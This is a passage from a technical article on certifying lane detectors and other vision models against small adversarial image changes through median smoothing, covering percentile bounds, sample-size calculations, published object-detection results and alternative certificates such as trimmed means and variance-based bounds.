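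A few outliers can shift the mean much further than the median. Suppose that 95 per cent of the detector's outputs scatter around pixel 616 with a standard deviation of 4 pixels, and that in the other 5 per cent it detects a crack in the road 150 pixels to the right. These outliers shift the mean by 7.5 pixels and the median by about 0.3.

A median also reduces a question about a number to a count of the answers on each side of a threshold. The median is at or below pixel 630 if at least half of the answers are, however far above 630 the others are. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) used this property in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* to certify regression against tampering with the training data. For image tampering, a proof about the median only has to limit how many of the noisy copies' answers can cross the threshold.

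### The theorem and its proof

Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, so that Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84. Φ⁻¹ is the reverse: it turns a share back into a z value. Chiang and colleagues prove that for every altered image x′ whose L2 distance from x is less than e,

Φ(−e/s) percentile on x ≤ median on x′ ≤ Φ(e/s) percentile on x

Both bounds come from the unaltered image.

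The proof starts by fixing a position t and asking what share of the noisy copies of an image give an answer at or below t:

share(x) = P(f(x + noise) ≤ t)

An attacker who changes the image changes this share. The key step is a limit on how fast it can change, which Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, proved for any function with values between 0 and 1. In terms of the share, their result is

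|Φ⁻¹(share(x′)) − Φ⁻¹(share(x))| ≤ (distance from x to x′) / s

This is because moving the image a tiny step in some direction makes noisy copies further out in that direction more likely and those on the opposite side less likely. The share therefore rises fastest if the copies with a measurement at or below t lie as far out in that direction as possible, filling everything on one side of a flat boundary. The share is then Φ(d/s), where d is the image's signed distance to the boundary, so Φ⁻¹(share) changes by exactly 1/s per unit of distance. For any other arrangement with the same share, it changes more slowly.

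The upper bound now takes a few lines. Choose t to be the Φ(e/s) percentile on the original image x. By the definition of a percentile,

Φ⁻¹(share(x)) ≥ e/s

The attacker can lower the left-hand side by less than e/s, so on the altered image

Φ⁻¹(share(x′)) > 0

The measurement is therefore still at or below t for more than half of the noisy copies of x′, so the median measurement is also at or below t.

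For the lower bound, take any t below the Φ(−e/s) percentile on x. Then Φ⁻¹(share(x)) is at most −e/s, and the attacker can raise it by less than e/s, so it stays below 0. Fewer than half of the noisy copies of x′ therefore give an answer at or below t, so the median on x′ is above t.

The proof does not depend on how the network works or how wide the image is. By the same argument, if the smoothed model outputs the p-th percentile instead of the median, the bounds are the percentiles Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − e/s) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + e/s).

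### A worked example

Chiang and colleagues used noise of 0.25 and a radius of 0.36 in their main experiment. The ratio e/s is then 1.44, and the bounds are the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. In an invented lane example, let the answers for row 400 follow a normal distribution around pixel 616 with a standard deviation of 4 pixels. The 92.5th percentile of a normal distribution lies 1.44 standard deviations above the middle, so

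largest shift = 1.44 × 4 = 5.8 pixels

The certified interval runs from about 610 to 622. With the previous section's camera, 5.8 pixels is well within the 16-pixel limit and corresponds to about 12 cm on the road at 20 m.

The attack in this example, however, has an L2 size of only 0.36, which changes each value by about a ninth of one brightness step if spread evenly over an input the size of Ultra Fast Lane Detection's. The noise has a standard deviation of 64 steps on every value, and its total L2 size is nearly 600 times the attack's. A standard deviation of 4 pixels therefore assumes a detector that works well on very grainy images.

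Reducing the noise can leave the bound unchanged or tighten it. For normally distributed answers, the largest shift is the standard deviation of the answers multiplied by e/s. Where the lane position responds linearly to the noise, halving the noise halves the standard deviation and doubles e/s, so the bound stays the same. More noise tightens the bound only if the spread of the answers grows less than proportionally, and less noise tightens it if heavy noise makes the detector lose the line.

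If the detector follows the crack in the road in 5 per cent of the noisy copies, placing the line 150 pixels too far right, the 92.5th percentile is still among the good outputs, about 7.8 pixels above 616 instead of 5.8. If it follows the crack in 10 per cent of the copies, the 92.5th percentile is on the crack, and the certificate allows a shift of about 150 pixels. The bound stays among the good outputs as long as outliers on one side make up less than Φ(−e/s) of the total, here 7.5 per cent. A detector that sometimes misses a line or swaps two lines also produces such outliers, which whole-lane certificates have to handle.

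### When the image may already be altered

The theorem uses percentiles from the clean image to bound the median on an attacked one. But the camera of a car on the road may supply an attacked image, and the car has no clean copy from which to compute those percentiles.

The same theorem solves this. If x′ is within distance e of x, then x is within distance e of x′. Swapping the two images gives

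Φ(−e/s) percentile on x′ ≤ median on x ≤ Φ(e/s) percentile on x′

So the software can compute the two percentiles on the image it receives, and the median for the clean image lies between them as long as the tampering was smaller than e. For example, if the percentiles are 612 and 626, the clean median is between those values.

An attacker can still widen the interval, but only by a limited amount. The general form of the theorem shows that the upper bound computed on x′ can't exceed the Φ(2e/s) percentile on the clean image. In the example, that is the 99.8th percentile, 11.5 pixels above the median, so the attacker could raise the upper end of the interval from 622 to at most about 628. A controller could slow down or alert the driver when the interval gets too wide.

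### Estimating the bounds from samples

The true percentiles would take infinitely many noisy copies, so in practice one runs the base model on n copies and sorts the answers:

K₁ ≤ K₂ ≤ … ≤ Kₙ

The 92.5th percentile of 2,000 answers is roughly the 1,850th smallest, but by chance that answer could fall slightly below the true percentile. A valid certificate must use a higher rank q, chosen so that the qth smallest answer, K_q, is almost certainly at or above the true percentile.

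K_q falls below the true p-th percentile only if at least q of the n answers do. Each answer falls below it with probability p (or less, if the detector returns only certain values), so the number that do so follows a binomial distribution. Therefore

P(K_q ≥ true percentile) ≥ P(Binomial(n, p) ≤ q − 1)

with equality when positions vary continuously. Written out, the right-hand side is the sum of C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to q − 1. The certificate uses the smallest q for which this sum reaches the required confidence.

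The formula printed by Chiang and colleagues sums from 1 to q, but it should sum from 0 to q − 1. For a single sample, with n = 1, q = 1 and p = 0.925, the printed formula gives a 92.5 per cent chance that one random answer lies at or above the 92.5th percentile. The corrected sum gives the real chance, 7.5 per cent. With thousands of samples, the mistake shifts the rank by only one place and hardly affects their results, but anyone who copies the formula for a small sample will get certificates that fail far more often than stated.

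With 2,000 samples and 99.999 per cent confidence, the upper bound for the example is near the 1,900th smallest value and, by symmetry, the lower bound is near the 100th. For normally distributed answers, the 1,900th value lies about 6.6 pixels from the middle, so the limited sample moves the bound outward by 0.8 pixels. Each bound fails with probability at most 0.001 per cent, so the interval fails with probability at most 0.002 per cent. The ranks depend only on the number of samples, the ratio e/s and the confidence, so software can look them up in advance and use them for every image.

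Larger radii need more extreme percentiles, which soon require more samples. The noise in the table is fixed at 0.25. The last column gives the smallest sample size for which the largest answer is a valid upper bound at 99.999 per cent confidence.

| L2 radius | Percentiles | Largest shift, normal answers with standard deviation 4 | Fewest samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.5 and 65.5 | 1.6 pixels | 28 |
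| 0.25 | 15.9 and 84.1 | 4.0 pixels | 67 |
| 0.36 | 7.5 and 92.5 | 5.8 pixels | 148 |
| 0.50 | 2.3 and 97.7 | 8.0 pixels | 501 |
| 0.75 | 0.13 and 99.87 | 12.0 pixels | 8,523 |
| 1.00 | 0.003 and 99.997 | 16.0 pixels | about 364,000 |

With 2,000 samples, the largest radius with a finite sample-based bound is about 0.63. Beyond that, the only valid upper bound is the edge of the image, which is vacuous. The shifts for the larger radii are also the least reliable in the table, because few detectors will have outputs that stay normally distributed as far out as the 99.997th percentile.

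The theorem applies to the exact median, but the software reports the median of a finite sample, which in the example typically differs by about a tenth of a pixel. The general form of the theorem can cover this difference. With 99.999 per cent confidence, the median of 2,000 samples on the attacked image is no higher than the 54.8th percentile for that image, and that percentile is no higher than the 94.1st for the clean image. Using the 94.1st percentile instead of the 92.5th therefore gives an upper bound on the number the car uses.

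### The object-detection experiment

Chiang and colleagues ran what is still the most detailed test of median smoothing, on a harder task than finding a lane line. They certified YOLOv3, an object detector already trained on the COCO collection of everyday photographs, on 5,000 test images without retraining it. They used the same radius, noise, sample size and confidence as the example above.

An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with four corner coordinates, a class label such as "dog" and a score for how likely the box is to contain an object. Chiang and colleagues bounded each coordinate separately and treated the label as a fifth number. They then tried all 16 combinations of the upper and lower coordinate bounds to find the box that fitted the true object worst. They counted a detection as certified if the upper and lower bounds on the label were equal and this worst box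 still passed the usual test of a correct detection, which is that the area it shares with the true box is more than half of the area the two boxes cover together.

Taking the median of a list of boxes is harder than taking the median of a number. The base model may find three objects in one noisy copy and four in the next, and the first box may be a dog in one list and a car in the next. To make the lists comparable, the experiment sorted the boxes by position or score. Binning first divided them into groups by label, by position on a three-by-three grid or by both, so that an extra dog in one copy would not shift the cars in the list. A denoising network also cleaned each noisy copy before YOLOv3 processed it. The denoiser doesn't weaken the proof, because it counts as part of the base model.

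The main measure was average precision, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, over a range of score thresholds. Certified average precision is a lower bound on average precision under every attack within the radius. YOLOv3 had an average precision of 48.66 per cent without smoothing. The table shows results for the smoothed detector with boxes sorted by position.

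| Binning | Average precision with / without denoiser | Certified with / without denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.51% / 5.85% | 1.24% / 0.14% |
| By label | 29.75% / 8.58% | 3.32% / 0.32% |
| By position | 28.90% / 8.03% | 2.67% / 0.32% |
| By both | 32.04% / 9.49% | 4.18% / 0.44% |

Denoising made the largest difference, adding about 20 percentage points to the ordinary average precision, and binning made the second largest. Sorting by position instead of score raised the ordinary average precision by 1.4 to 4.5 points under every form of binning, but its effect on the certified average precision was mixed. With binning by position alone, it lowered the certified average precision from 3.23 to 2.67 per cent.

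A better base model did not improve certified average precision. Mask R-CNN and Faster R-CNN both beat YOLOv3 before smoothing, with average precision above 50 per cent, but their certified average precision was only 1.67 and 1.54 per cent respectively.

A certified average precision of about 4 per cent is far too low for use in a car, as Chiang and colleagues and one of the NeurIPS reviewers agree. But it is a limited measure of how well the box positions are certified. When the detector kept only boxes with a score of at least 0.8, it found 20.87 per cent of the objects, and 11.44 per cent had a certified box, which is more than half of those it found. Precision fell much further, from 91.93 to 29.73 per cent, because certified precision divides by the largest number of boxes that could appear under any attack. Many entries in the sorted list could contain a box or be empty, and each of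 these counts against the detector.

Certified precision also fell quickly as the radius grew. On the first 500 images, again at a score threshold of 0.8, it dropped from 63.13 per cent at a radius of 0.10 to 15.82 per cent at 0.50, while the certified share of objects fell only from 13.46 to 6.78 per cent.

A lane position on a fixed row avoids much of this trouble if the detector has a fixed output for each line. Each noisy copy then gives one number to sort instead of a list of boxes, with no labels or corners to combine. A detector with many interchangeable candidate lines has the same matching problem as YOLOv3. Noise can reduce accuracy in both kinds of lane detector. The fall in average precision from 48.66 to 32.04 per cent happened without any attack, and a lane detector's median over noisy copies may also be further from the painted line than its usual prediction.

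Chiang and colleagues also attacked their best smoothed detector within the certified radius, using Dense Adversary Generation, an established attack on object detectors. The attack reduced the share of objects found by only 1.1 per cent. This suggested to them that the bound is probably quite loose and the detector much more robust than the certificate can show.

That may be right, but the attack was weak. It chose how to change the image by averaging the effect over 5 noisy copies, whereas the detector's answer depended on 2,000. Salman and colleagues tested a similar attack on smoothed image classifiers and found that it kept getting stronger until it used about 128 copies. With only one copy, it did worse than an attack that ignored the smoothing. The true worst case lies somewhere between the 1.1 per cent found with this attack and the certificate.

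### Averaging with output limits

The mean can have a certificate too, if the base model's answers always lie between known limits l and u. Chiang and colleagues derive it from the result of Salman and colleagues by rescaling the answers to run from 0 to 1. If m is the mean on the original image after rescaling, the rescaled mean on the attacked image lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − e/s) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) + e/s)

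In the lane example, the base model's outputs can range from 0 to 1,280, the width of the image, and their mean is 616. The bounds are about pixel 88 and pixel 1,175. They span nearly the whole image and are therefore vacuous, even though the outputs lie within a few pixels of each other. The formula uses only the mean and the limits, so the bounds must also hold for a base model that outputs 0 on about half the copies and 1,280 on the rest.

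Narrower limits tighten the bound, but even if the software clips every answer to a fixed window from 516 to 716, the mean can still move by 85 pixels. The bound is also loosest for answers near the middle of the permitted range, where a car's own lane lines usually meet in the distance.

### Acceptance probabilities and trimmed means

Another way to certify a number is to define an accepted range and count how often noisy answers fall inside it. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, start from this idea. If a share p of the answers on the clean image is acceptable, then at least a share P remains acceptable under every attack up to the radius

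e = s × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P))

This certificate applies to a single run of the base model on one noisy copy. With P set to 80 per cent, up to one run in five may give an unacceptable answer. In the lane example, 85 per cent of answers lie within 5.76 pixels of the middle (rounded to 5.8 earlier), so the radius for P = 80 per cent is only about 0.05.

The formula also gives a radius for the median. If more than half of the answers lie in a range, so does their median, and setting P to 50 per cent gives a radius of 0.26. The percentile bound gives 0.36 for the same range. Counting acceptable answers gives the smaller radius because it allows the attacker to push answers out at both ends of the range at once. But to move the median past the upper end, the attacker needs half of the answers above that end, and answers pushed out at the lower end do not help.

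*RS-Reg* then averages the noisy answers. One extreme answer can spoil an average, so the output again needs limits. The main guarantee holds only as the number of samples approaches infinity, so with finite samples the user has to accept a wider range. In a test on estimating a camera's position from a photograph, this meant extending the tolerance from 5 m to as much as 15 m. Averaging made the position estimates more accurate, but its certified radii were smaller than those for the base model with noise, mainly because the output limits were so far apart.

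Trimming removes the need for limits. Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models*, sort the n noisy answers, discard a share α at each end and average the rest. With α at 0 this is the mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median. If no more than αn of the answers are unacceptable, trimming removes every one that could do harm, and the average of the rest must lie in the accepted range. The chance of an acceptable result is therefore at least

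P(Binomial(n, 1 − q) ≤ αn)

where q is the chance that one noisy answer on the attacked image is acceptable, and αn is rounded to a whole number. For q = 90 per cent and 50 samples, discarding 15 per cent at each end raises the chance to 94 per cent, and discarding 20 per cent raises it to 99 per cent. Discarding less than about 13.6 per cent may give a worse guarantee than a single run.

This guarantee covers the average of a finite sample, which is what the software reports, but its radius is smaller than that of the theorem for the exact median. In the lane example, with 2,000 samples and 49 per cent discarded at each end, the result stays within 5.76 pixels of the middle with 99.999 per cent probability for attacks up to about 0.22.

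Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues also tested their method on camera positions, using three outdoor scenes with a tolerance of 5 m in two and 1 m in the other. Trimming reduced the certified error compared with the base model in all three scenes. Some images got no certificate, often because of poor light or an obstructed view. The test is only a loose guide to lane keeping, because 5 m is more than the width of a motorway lane and the estimates of p had only 75 per cent confidence.

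### Using the variance and the gradient

In *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, Zhang and Frank (2026) return to mean smoothing and derive bounds that don't require the output to be limited. They object that earlier certificates guarantee closeness to the base model's output or to the true value, although the deployed system outputs the smoothed prediction. Their certificates limit how far the smoothed prediction can move. The objection applies to *RS-Reg* and trimming, but not to the percentile bound, which also bounds the smoothed prediction.

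Their simplest certificate uses only C, the variance of the noisy answers. An attack makes some noisy images more likely and others less likely. The mean moves furthest if the answers rise and fall in exact proportion to this change in likelihood, and for such a base model the shift is

largest shift = √C × √(exp(e²/s²) − 1)

Solving for the radius that keeps the shift below a tolerance τ gives

e = s × √(ln(1 + τ²/C))

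In the lane example, C is 16, the square of the 4-pixel standard deviation. A tolerance of 5.76 pixels then gives a radius of about 0.265 for the mean, compared with 0.36 for the median. At a radius of 0.36, the bound based only on variance allows the mean to shift by up to 10.5 pixels. The bounds are close at a radius of 0.10, where they are 1.7 pixels for the mean and 1.6 for the median. The exponential in the mean's bound widens the gap quickly, and at 0.50 the bounds are 29 and 8 pixels.

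The variance doesn't show whether the answers respond steadily to changes in the image or jump about. Zhang and Frank add this information through the gradient of the smoothed model, which measures how fast its prediction changes in the most sensitive direction. If the gradient has size g, the bound becomes

largest shift = √(C − s²g²) × √(exp(e²/s²) − 1 − e²/s²) + e × g

The last term is the shift of a linear model, and the first term covers the variance that a linear fit can't explain. For a linear model, s²g² equals C and the first term disappears. In the lane example, g is then 4/0.25 = 16 pixels per unit of L2 distance, and an attack of size 0.36 moves the mean by at most 5.76 pixels, so the gradient recovers the full radius of 0.36. If the linear part accounts for only 90 per cent of the variance, the bound at 0.36 rises to 8.3 pixels.

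The table compares the certificates for a 5.76-pixel shift in the example, assuming the percentiles, variance and other properties of the noisy answers are known exactly.

| Certificate | Predictor it describes | L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Percentile bound | Exact median | 0.36 |
| Output limits of 0 and 1,280 | Exact mean | 0.003 |
| *RS-Reg*, 80 per cent acceptance | One run on a noisy copy | 0.05 |
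| Trimming, 49 per cent at each end | Trimmed mean of 2,000 runs, with 99.999 per cent probability | 0.22 |
| Variance | Exact mean | 0.265 |
| Variance and gradient | Exact mean | 0.265 to 0.36, depending on the gradient |

The example favors the percentile bound because normally distributed answers have thin tails and the same median and mean. The methods may rank differently on real detectors. The published comparisons don't show whether they do, because Zhang and Frank compared their certificates with trimming, not with the percentile bound.

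In one of their tests, a network estimated the angle of rotated handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 degrees. The certificate that used the mean, variance, gradient and output limits had an average radius of 0.210 over 100 images, compared with 0.120 for trimming and 0.090 without the gradient. In another test, a network estimated people's ages from photographs, with a tolerance of 6 years. The average radii were 2.15 with the gradient, 1.65 without it and 0.82 for trimming, which gave no certificate for 59 of the 100 faces. All the methods used a "success probability" of 90 per cent, but for trimming this is the chance of an acceptable prediction, while for the other certificates it is the statistical confidence in the estimates.

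The estimates are also the weak point of the new certificates. The binomial calculation for percentiles is valid for any sample size and distribution of answers. Zhang and Frank's confidence limits for the variance and gradient rely on an approximation that is exact only for infinitely large samples, though they found it accurate from about 10,000 samples. When they attacked the digit network on 100 images, the attack usually had to be more than three times the certified radius to break the tolerance, but for two images a change smaller than the certified radius was enough. They attribute these two failures to sampling error, which their 95 per cent confidence level allows for. At 20 frames per second, a 2 per cent failure rate would produce a wrong certificate every two or three seconds.

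## Certifying row anchors and keypoints

A row-anchor detector such as Ultra Fast Lane Detection can locate a lane by choosing one cell on each row, or an extra cell for "no lane". This choice can be certified in two ways. A class certificate proves that the chosen cell stays the same, with the cells treated as unrelated labels. An index certificate uses the percentile bound for the cell number, treated as a measurement, to prove that it moves by at most k cells.

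### The same cell or a nearby cell

For a class certificate, the smoothed model runs the detector on many noisy copies and reports the cell with the most votes. Let p₁ be the winner's share of the votes and p₂ the runner-up's. The standard radius for smoothed classifiers, which Fischer and colleagues also use, is

radius = (s/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

Software often estimates only p₁ and assumes that all other votes go to the runner-up, which gives the simpler radius s × Φ⁻¹(p₁).

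Suppose a lane line runs close to the boundary between cells 48 and 49, and cell 48 gets 52 per cent of the votes while cell 49 gets 48 per cent. With noise of 0.25, the class certificate has a radius of only 0.0125. With 2,000 noisy copies, there is no certificate at all, because 52 per cent of the votes is too few to establish a majority with 99.9 per cent confidence.

The detector is still very stable, because every copy puts the line in one of two neighbouring cells. All the percentiles are therefore 48 or 49, so the median can move by at most one cell. With 2,000 copies, this holds up to a radius of about 0.63, the largest the sample size allows.

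If m is the median cell, the radius for a move of at most k cells is

radius = s × Φ⁻¹(the smaller of P(cell ≤ m + k) and P(cell ≥ m − k))

An index certificate can do better even when it allows no movement. Suppose cells 46 to 50 get 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 per cent of the votes. The table assumes these shares are exact.

| Claim about the reported cell | L2 radius |
|---|---|
| Cell 48 keeps the most votes, simple formula | 0 |
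| Cell 48 keeps the most votes, full formula | 0.11 |
| The median stays in cell 48 | 0.17 |
| The median moves by at most one cell | 0.41 |

As in the comparison with *RS-Reg*, the median does better because votes pushed down don't help to raise it, while a class certificate counts every vote that leaves cell 48 as a loss.

How many cells of movement are acceptable depends on how wide the cells are. The table below gives the settings that Qin and colleagues report for the first and second versions of Ultra Fast Lane Detection. It also gives the cell widths on the road for the earlier example camera, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

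| Version and benchmark | Row anchors | Cells per row | Cell width | At 10 m | At 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both, TuSimple | 56 | 100 | 12.8 pixels | 13 cm | 64 cm |
| First, CULane | 28 | 150 | 10.9 pixels | 11 cm | 55 cm |
| Second, CULane | 18 | 200 | 8.2 pixels | 8 cm | 41 cm |

The earlier limit of about 16 pixels at 20 m allows a shift of one TuSimple cell but not two. At 50 m, moving both lines by one cell uses up nearly all of the 0.668 m beside the car.

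### When the position is an average

Ultra Fast Lane Detection can also report the probability-weighted average of the cell positions. This output is continuous, so there is no chosen cell for a class certificate to cover. The percentile bound still applies and can be narrower than a cell. In the previous section's example, it was 5.8 pixels, less than half the width of a TuSimple cell.

Going back to a single chosen cell would reduce accuracy. On CULane, Qin and colleagues reported an F-measure of 74.70 for their second version, which uses the average, against 67.24 for ordinary classification with the highest-scoring cell. Part of the gain comes from training losses that account for the order of the cells.

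The software should compute a position for each noisy copy and then take the median of those positions. Averaging each cell's probability over the copies before computing a position gives exactly the mean of the positions, and the certificate for a mean with output limits was nearly vacuous.

Averaging over cells can also give a narrow certified interval when the network is unsure where the line is. Suppose that, on every noisy copy, the network gives half the probability to a painted line in cell 40 and half to a tar seam in cell 60. The average is cell 50, which contains neither, and the certified interval around it is narrow. If the detector instead chose the highest-scoring cell, small changes in the noise would make it alternate between 40 and 60, so the interval would be wide and the uncertainty visible. The spread of probability within each row is therefore worth checking as well as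 the width of the certified interval.

### Line anchors and duplicate removal

LaneATT locates each candidate line at 72 fixed heights, about one for every ten pixels of a TuSimple image. Once the software has selected a line, its position at each height is a number, like any row-anchor position. The difficulty is in selecting the line. Tabelini explains that the detector keeps 1,000 of 2,782 possible anchors and that each produces a candidate, so the result depends heavily on non-maximum suppression, the step that filters out near-duplicates.

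Median smoothing can treat this step as part of the base model. Chiang and colleagues did this for object detectors, smoothing the whole process from candidates to final boxes as one function. For a lane detector, the function would return, for example, the position on row 400 of the nearest surviving line to the left of the car. If noise changes which near-duplicate survives, the position shifts by a few pixels and the percentiles hardly change. A class certificate for the surviving anchor would then fail, as it did for the two neighbouring cells.

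Near-duplicate candidates can still be far apart at long range. LaneATT measures the distance between two candidates as their average horizontal separation over the heights they share. Two lines that are 5 pixels apart at 25 heights and 40 pixels apart at the five farthest have a distance of only 10.8 pixels. If the filter treats them as duplicates, the far end of the detected lane can shift by 40 pixels depending on which line it keeps, so the certificate has to be computed at the look-ahead distance.

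*Polar R-CNN* (2024) presents a line-anchor detector without this suppression step, partly because the step is sensitive to its threshold. Omitting the step removes one source of sudden changes in the output but does not change how the certificate works.

### Lanes that go missing

A class certificate treats "no lane" as one more label, so it covers a line's presence and position together. An index certificate needs a number for "no lane", and the choice matters. In the first version of Ultra Fast Lane Detection, the extra cell would naturally be number 101, just beyond the right edge of a TuSimple image. The second version uses −1, beyond the left edge. Chiang and colleagues fill missing entries with infinity.

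Recording misses as infinity puts them at the top of the sorted list. At a radius of 0.36, the upper bound is the 92.5th percentile, so a line that the detector misses in more than 7.5 per cent of noisy copies has no finite upper bound. With 2,000 copies, the bound is near the 1,900th answer, so misses in about 5 per cent of copies are enough to make it infinite. Recording misses as −1 causes the same problem for the lower bound.

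Certifying a line's existence separately from its position avoids mixing up the two failures. The second version of Ultra Fast Lane Detection suits this approach because it already has a separate output for existence. The software can take percentiles of the position across all noisy copies, including those where the existence output is negative, and decide existence by majority vote. If a share q of the copies reports the line, the vote stays positive up to a radius of s × Φ⁻¹(q), which is 0.32 for q = 90 per cent.

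The position may then have a finite bound at 0.36 while an attack of the same size could still make the line disappear, so a claim about both holds only up to 0.32. Lowering the share of votes needed to report a line can extend the claim to 0.36. An attack of that size can reduce a 90 per cent share to no less than 43.7 per cent, so a line that needs only 40 per cent of the votes would still be reported. The lower threshold also produces more phantom lines. Certifying that an absent line stays absent at this radius would require false detections in fewer than 4.5 per cent of copies, compared with 7.5 per cent under majority voting.

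### Lanes that swap places

A detector with several lane slots can detect a line correctly but assign it to the wrong slot. If the slot for the car's left line contains the next line to the left in more than 7.5 per cent of noisy copies, the lower bound jumps to that line. For a lane 3.6 m wide, the jump is 180 pixels at 20 m ahead, more than ten times the tolerance.

The fixed slots of Ultra Fast Lane Detection avoid the matching problem of object detectors, but the network can still confuse slots when a marking is faint or the car is changing lanes. For detectors that return an unordered list, sorting the lines from left to right helps only if the detector finds the same lines in every copy. If four lines cross a row at pixels 150, 500, 860 and 1,210 and the detector misses the first in one copy, sorting moves the other three one slot to the left in that copy.

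Chiang and colleagues reduced the same problem by binning boxes before sorting them. For lanes, the natural bins are the two sides of the car, and the software selects the nearest line on each side. An extra or missing line further out then does not affect the two that matter for steering.

This rule becomes unstable when the car is almost on top of a line, because noise can make the line appear on either side. The wide interval then fairly describes the output, since the software may alternate between two lanes. A controller could keep following the line it was tracking before the lane change, but the certificate would also have to cover the tracking software and the earlier frames it uses.

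### Confidence over many rows

Two lines on 56 rows require 336 claims, because each position needs an upper bound, a lower bound and a presence vote. If each claim has 99.999 per cent confidence, the chance that at least one is wrong is at most 0.34 per cent.

The errors can be added even though the claims are closely related, so one set of noisy copies can serve all the rows. Dividing the permitted error equally among the claims is called the Bonferroni correction. For a total error of 0.1 per cent, each of the 336 claims may have an error of about three in a million. In the earlier example with 2,000 copies, the correction moves the upper bound by less than a tenth of a pixel.

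At 20 frames per second, this still permits a faulty certificate every 50 seconds on average. Reducing the error rate to one in a million frames, or about one every 14 hours of driving, widens the interval by only about a third of a pixel on each side. Certifying only the rows that the controller reads reduces the number of claims further.

The Holm correction can certify more rows than Bonferroni for the same total error, but it requires yes-or-no claims, such as "the line on this row moves by at most one cell". For each claim, the software calculates a p-value, which is the probability of votes at least this favourable if the claim were only just false. It sorts the N p-values and compares the smallest with the total error divided by N, the next with the total divided by N − 1, and so on until one fails. Suppose three rows have p-values of 0.0002, 0.0004 and 0.0008, and the permitted total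 error is 0.001. Bonferroni compares each with 0.00033 and certifies only the first row, while Holm compares them with 0.00033, 0.0005 and 0.001 and certifies all three.

Fischer and colleagues, who applied both corrections to pixel labels, also addressed the problem that one unstable pixel can prevent the whole image from being certified. Their method sets a threshold τ, abstains on pixels where it can't confirm that the winning label's share is above τ, and certifies all the other pixels at a radius of s × Φ⁻¹(τ). In a simulation with 100 outputs, one was wrong five times as often as the rest. As the error rates rose, the methods that had to certify all 100 eventually failed because of that output, whereas the new method, using 1,000 noisy copies, still certified nearly all of them.

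On 100 street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, at half resolution and a radius of 0.17, Fischer and colleagues certified the correct label for 88 per cent of pixels and abstained on 6 per cent. The ordinary network labelled 96 per cent correctly. Certification took 76 seconds per image, compared with 0.39 seconds for the ordinary network. At quarter resolution and a radius of 0.41, they certified the correct label for 83 per cent of pixels, and each image took 229 seconds. Testing every pixel took about 30 seconds by itself with 100 copies of the image. A lane detector with a few hundred claims to test would avoid most of that time, but it would still have to run the network on every copy.

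Abstaining also makes sense for lanes. If a passing lorry hides the line on a few rows, the software can withhold those rows and keep the certificates for the others, but it must then prevent the controller from steering by the withheld rows. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) offers a milder response for masks, certifying a broader label where the exact one is uncertain. The equivalent for lanes is to widen the permitted movement on a difficult row from one cell to two.

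### One attack on many outputs

Separate certificates allow for an attacker who moves every row and both lines to their limits at once. A real attacker must cause all these shifts with a single altered image, so a joint certificate might be tighter. However, Schuchardt and colleagues show that combining ordinary certificates gains nothing when each is only an L2 radius, because any attack larger than all the radii is outside every certificate, wherever in the image it makes its changes.

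Localized smoothing addresses this by varying the noise for each output, with little noise in the part of the image that the output depends on most and more elsewhere. An attacker who concentrates the perturbation on one part then has less effect on outputs that depend mostly on another.

An invented calculation gives an idea of the possible gain for the lane centre. Suppose the left line depends mainly on the left half of the image and the right line on the right half. Each line gets noise of 0.25 in its own half and 1.0 in the other, and its noisy positions still have a standard deviation of 4 pixels. If an attack changes the two halves by L2 sizes a and b, the left line moves by at most

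4 × √(a²/0.25² + b²/1.0²) pixels

and the right line by the same formula with a and b exchanged. An attack of size 0.36 that is confined to the left half can move the left line by 5.8 pixels and the right line by 1.4, so the centre moves by at most 3.6. The worst attack divides its effort equally and moves the centre by up to 4.2 pixels, compared with 5.8 when the two lines have separate certificates with equal noise.

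Calculating the lane centre for each noisy copy and taking percentiles of those values is a simpler way to get a similar result. If the errors of the two lines are independent, the standard deviation of the centre is 2.8 pixels and its bound is 4.1 pixels. If both lines always move together, the bound is 5.8 pixels, as it should be. This method needs only one set of noisy copies and doesn't require assuming which part of the image each line depends on.

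That assumption is doubtful for lane detectors. Qin and colleagues designed theirs to use the whole image, so that it could infer a hidden line from the other lines, the shape of the road and the direction of other cars. Strong noise in the far half would remove some of this information. Localized smoothing also needs many samples. In their segmentation tests, Schuchardt and colleagues used 15 noise patterns per image, each with 10,240 samples. With the same total of 153,600 samples, ordinary smoothing did better than localized smoothing in most settings, though localized smoothing kept an advantage for some of the most accurate models.

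*Center Smoothing* (2021) bounds how far an entire output can move. Its prediction is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. Suppose a ball of radius R around that centre contains more than half of the noisy outputs under every permitted attack. The smallest ball for an attacked image then has a radius of at most R. It must also overlap the first ball, because it contains at least half of the attacked image's noisy outputs and the first ball contains more than half of them. The prediction can therefore move by at most 2R.

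For a lane, the distance between two outputs could be the largest sideways difference on any row. In the running example, 2R would be 14 pixels if all 56 rows moved together and about 26 pixels if their errors were independent. Separate percentile bounds are much narrower, even after the Bonferroni correction. The method is more useful for detectors that return lines in no fixed order, because one can choose a distance that ignores the order.

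### Verified keypoints on aircraft

The closest published work on certified keypoints, *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024), is about parked aircraft. It aims to prove that software can still work out an aircraft's position and orientation (its pose) from a photograph when people or vehicles appear in the scene or it changes in other ways. A network produces a heatmap for each of 23 keypoints on the aircraft, and the brightest pixel in each heatmap marks the keypoint. A second program calculates the pose from these points.

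Their method doesn't use noise. A verification tool calculates which heatmaps the network could produce for every image in the threat set, which makes the result a proof without a confidence level. The threat set contains an original photograph, a few altered versions of it and all blends of these images:

image = w₀ × original + w₁ × first altered version + w₂ × second altered version + …

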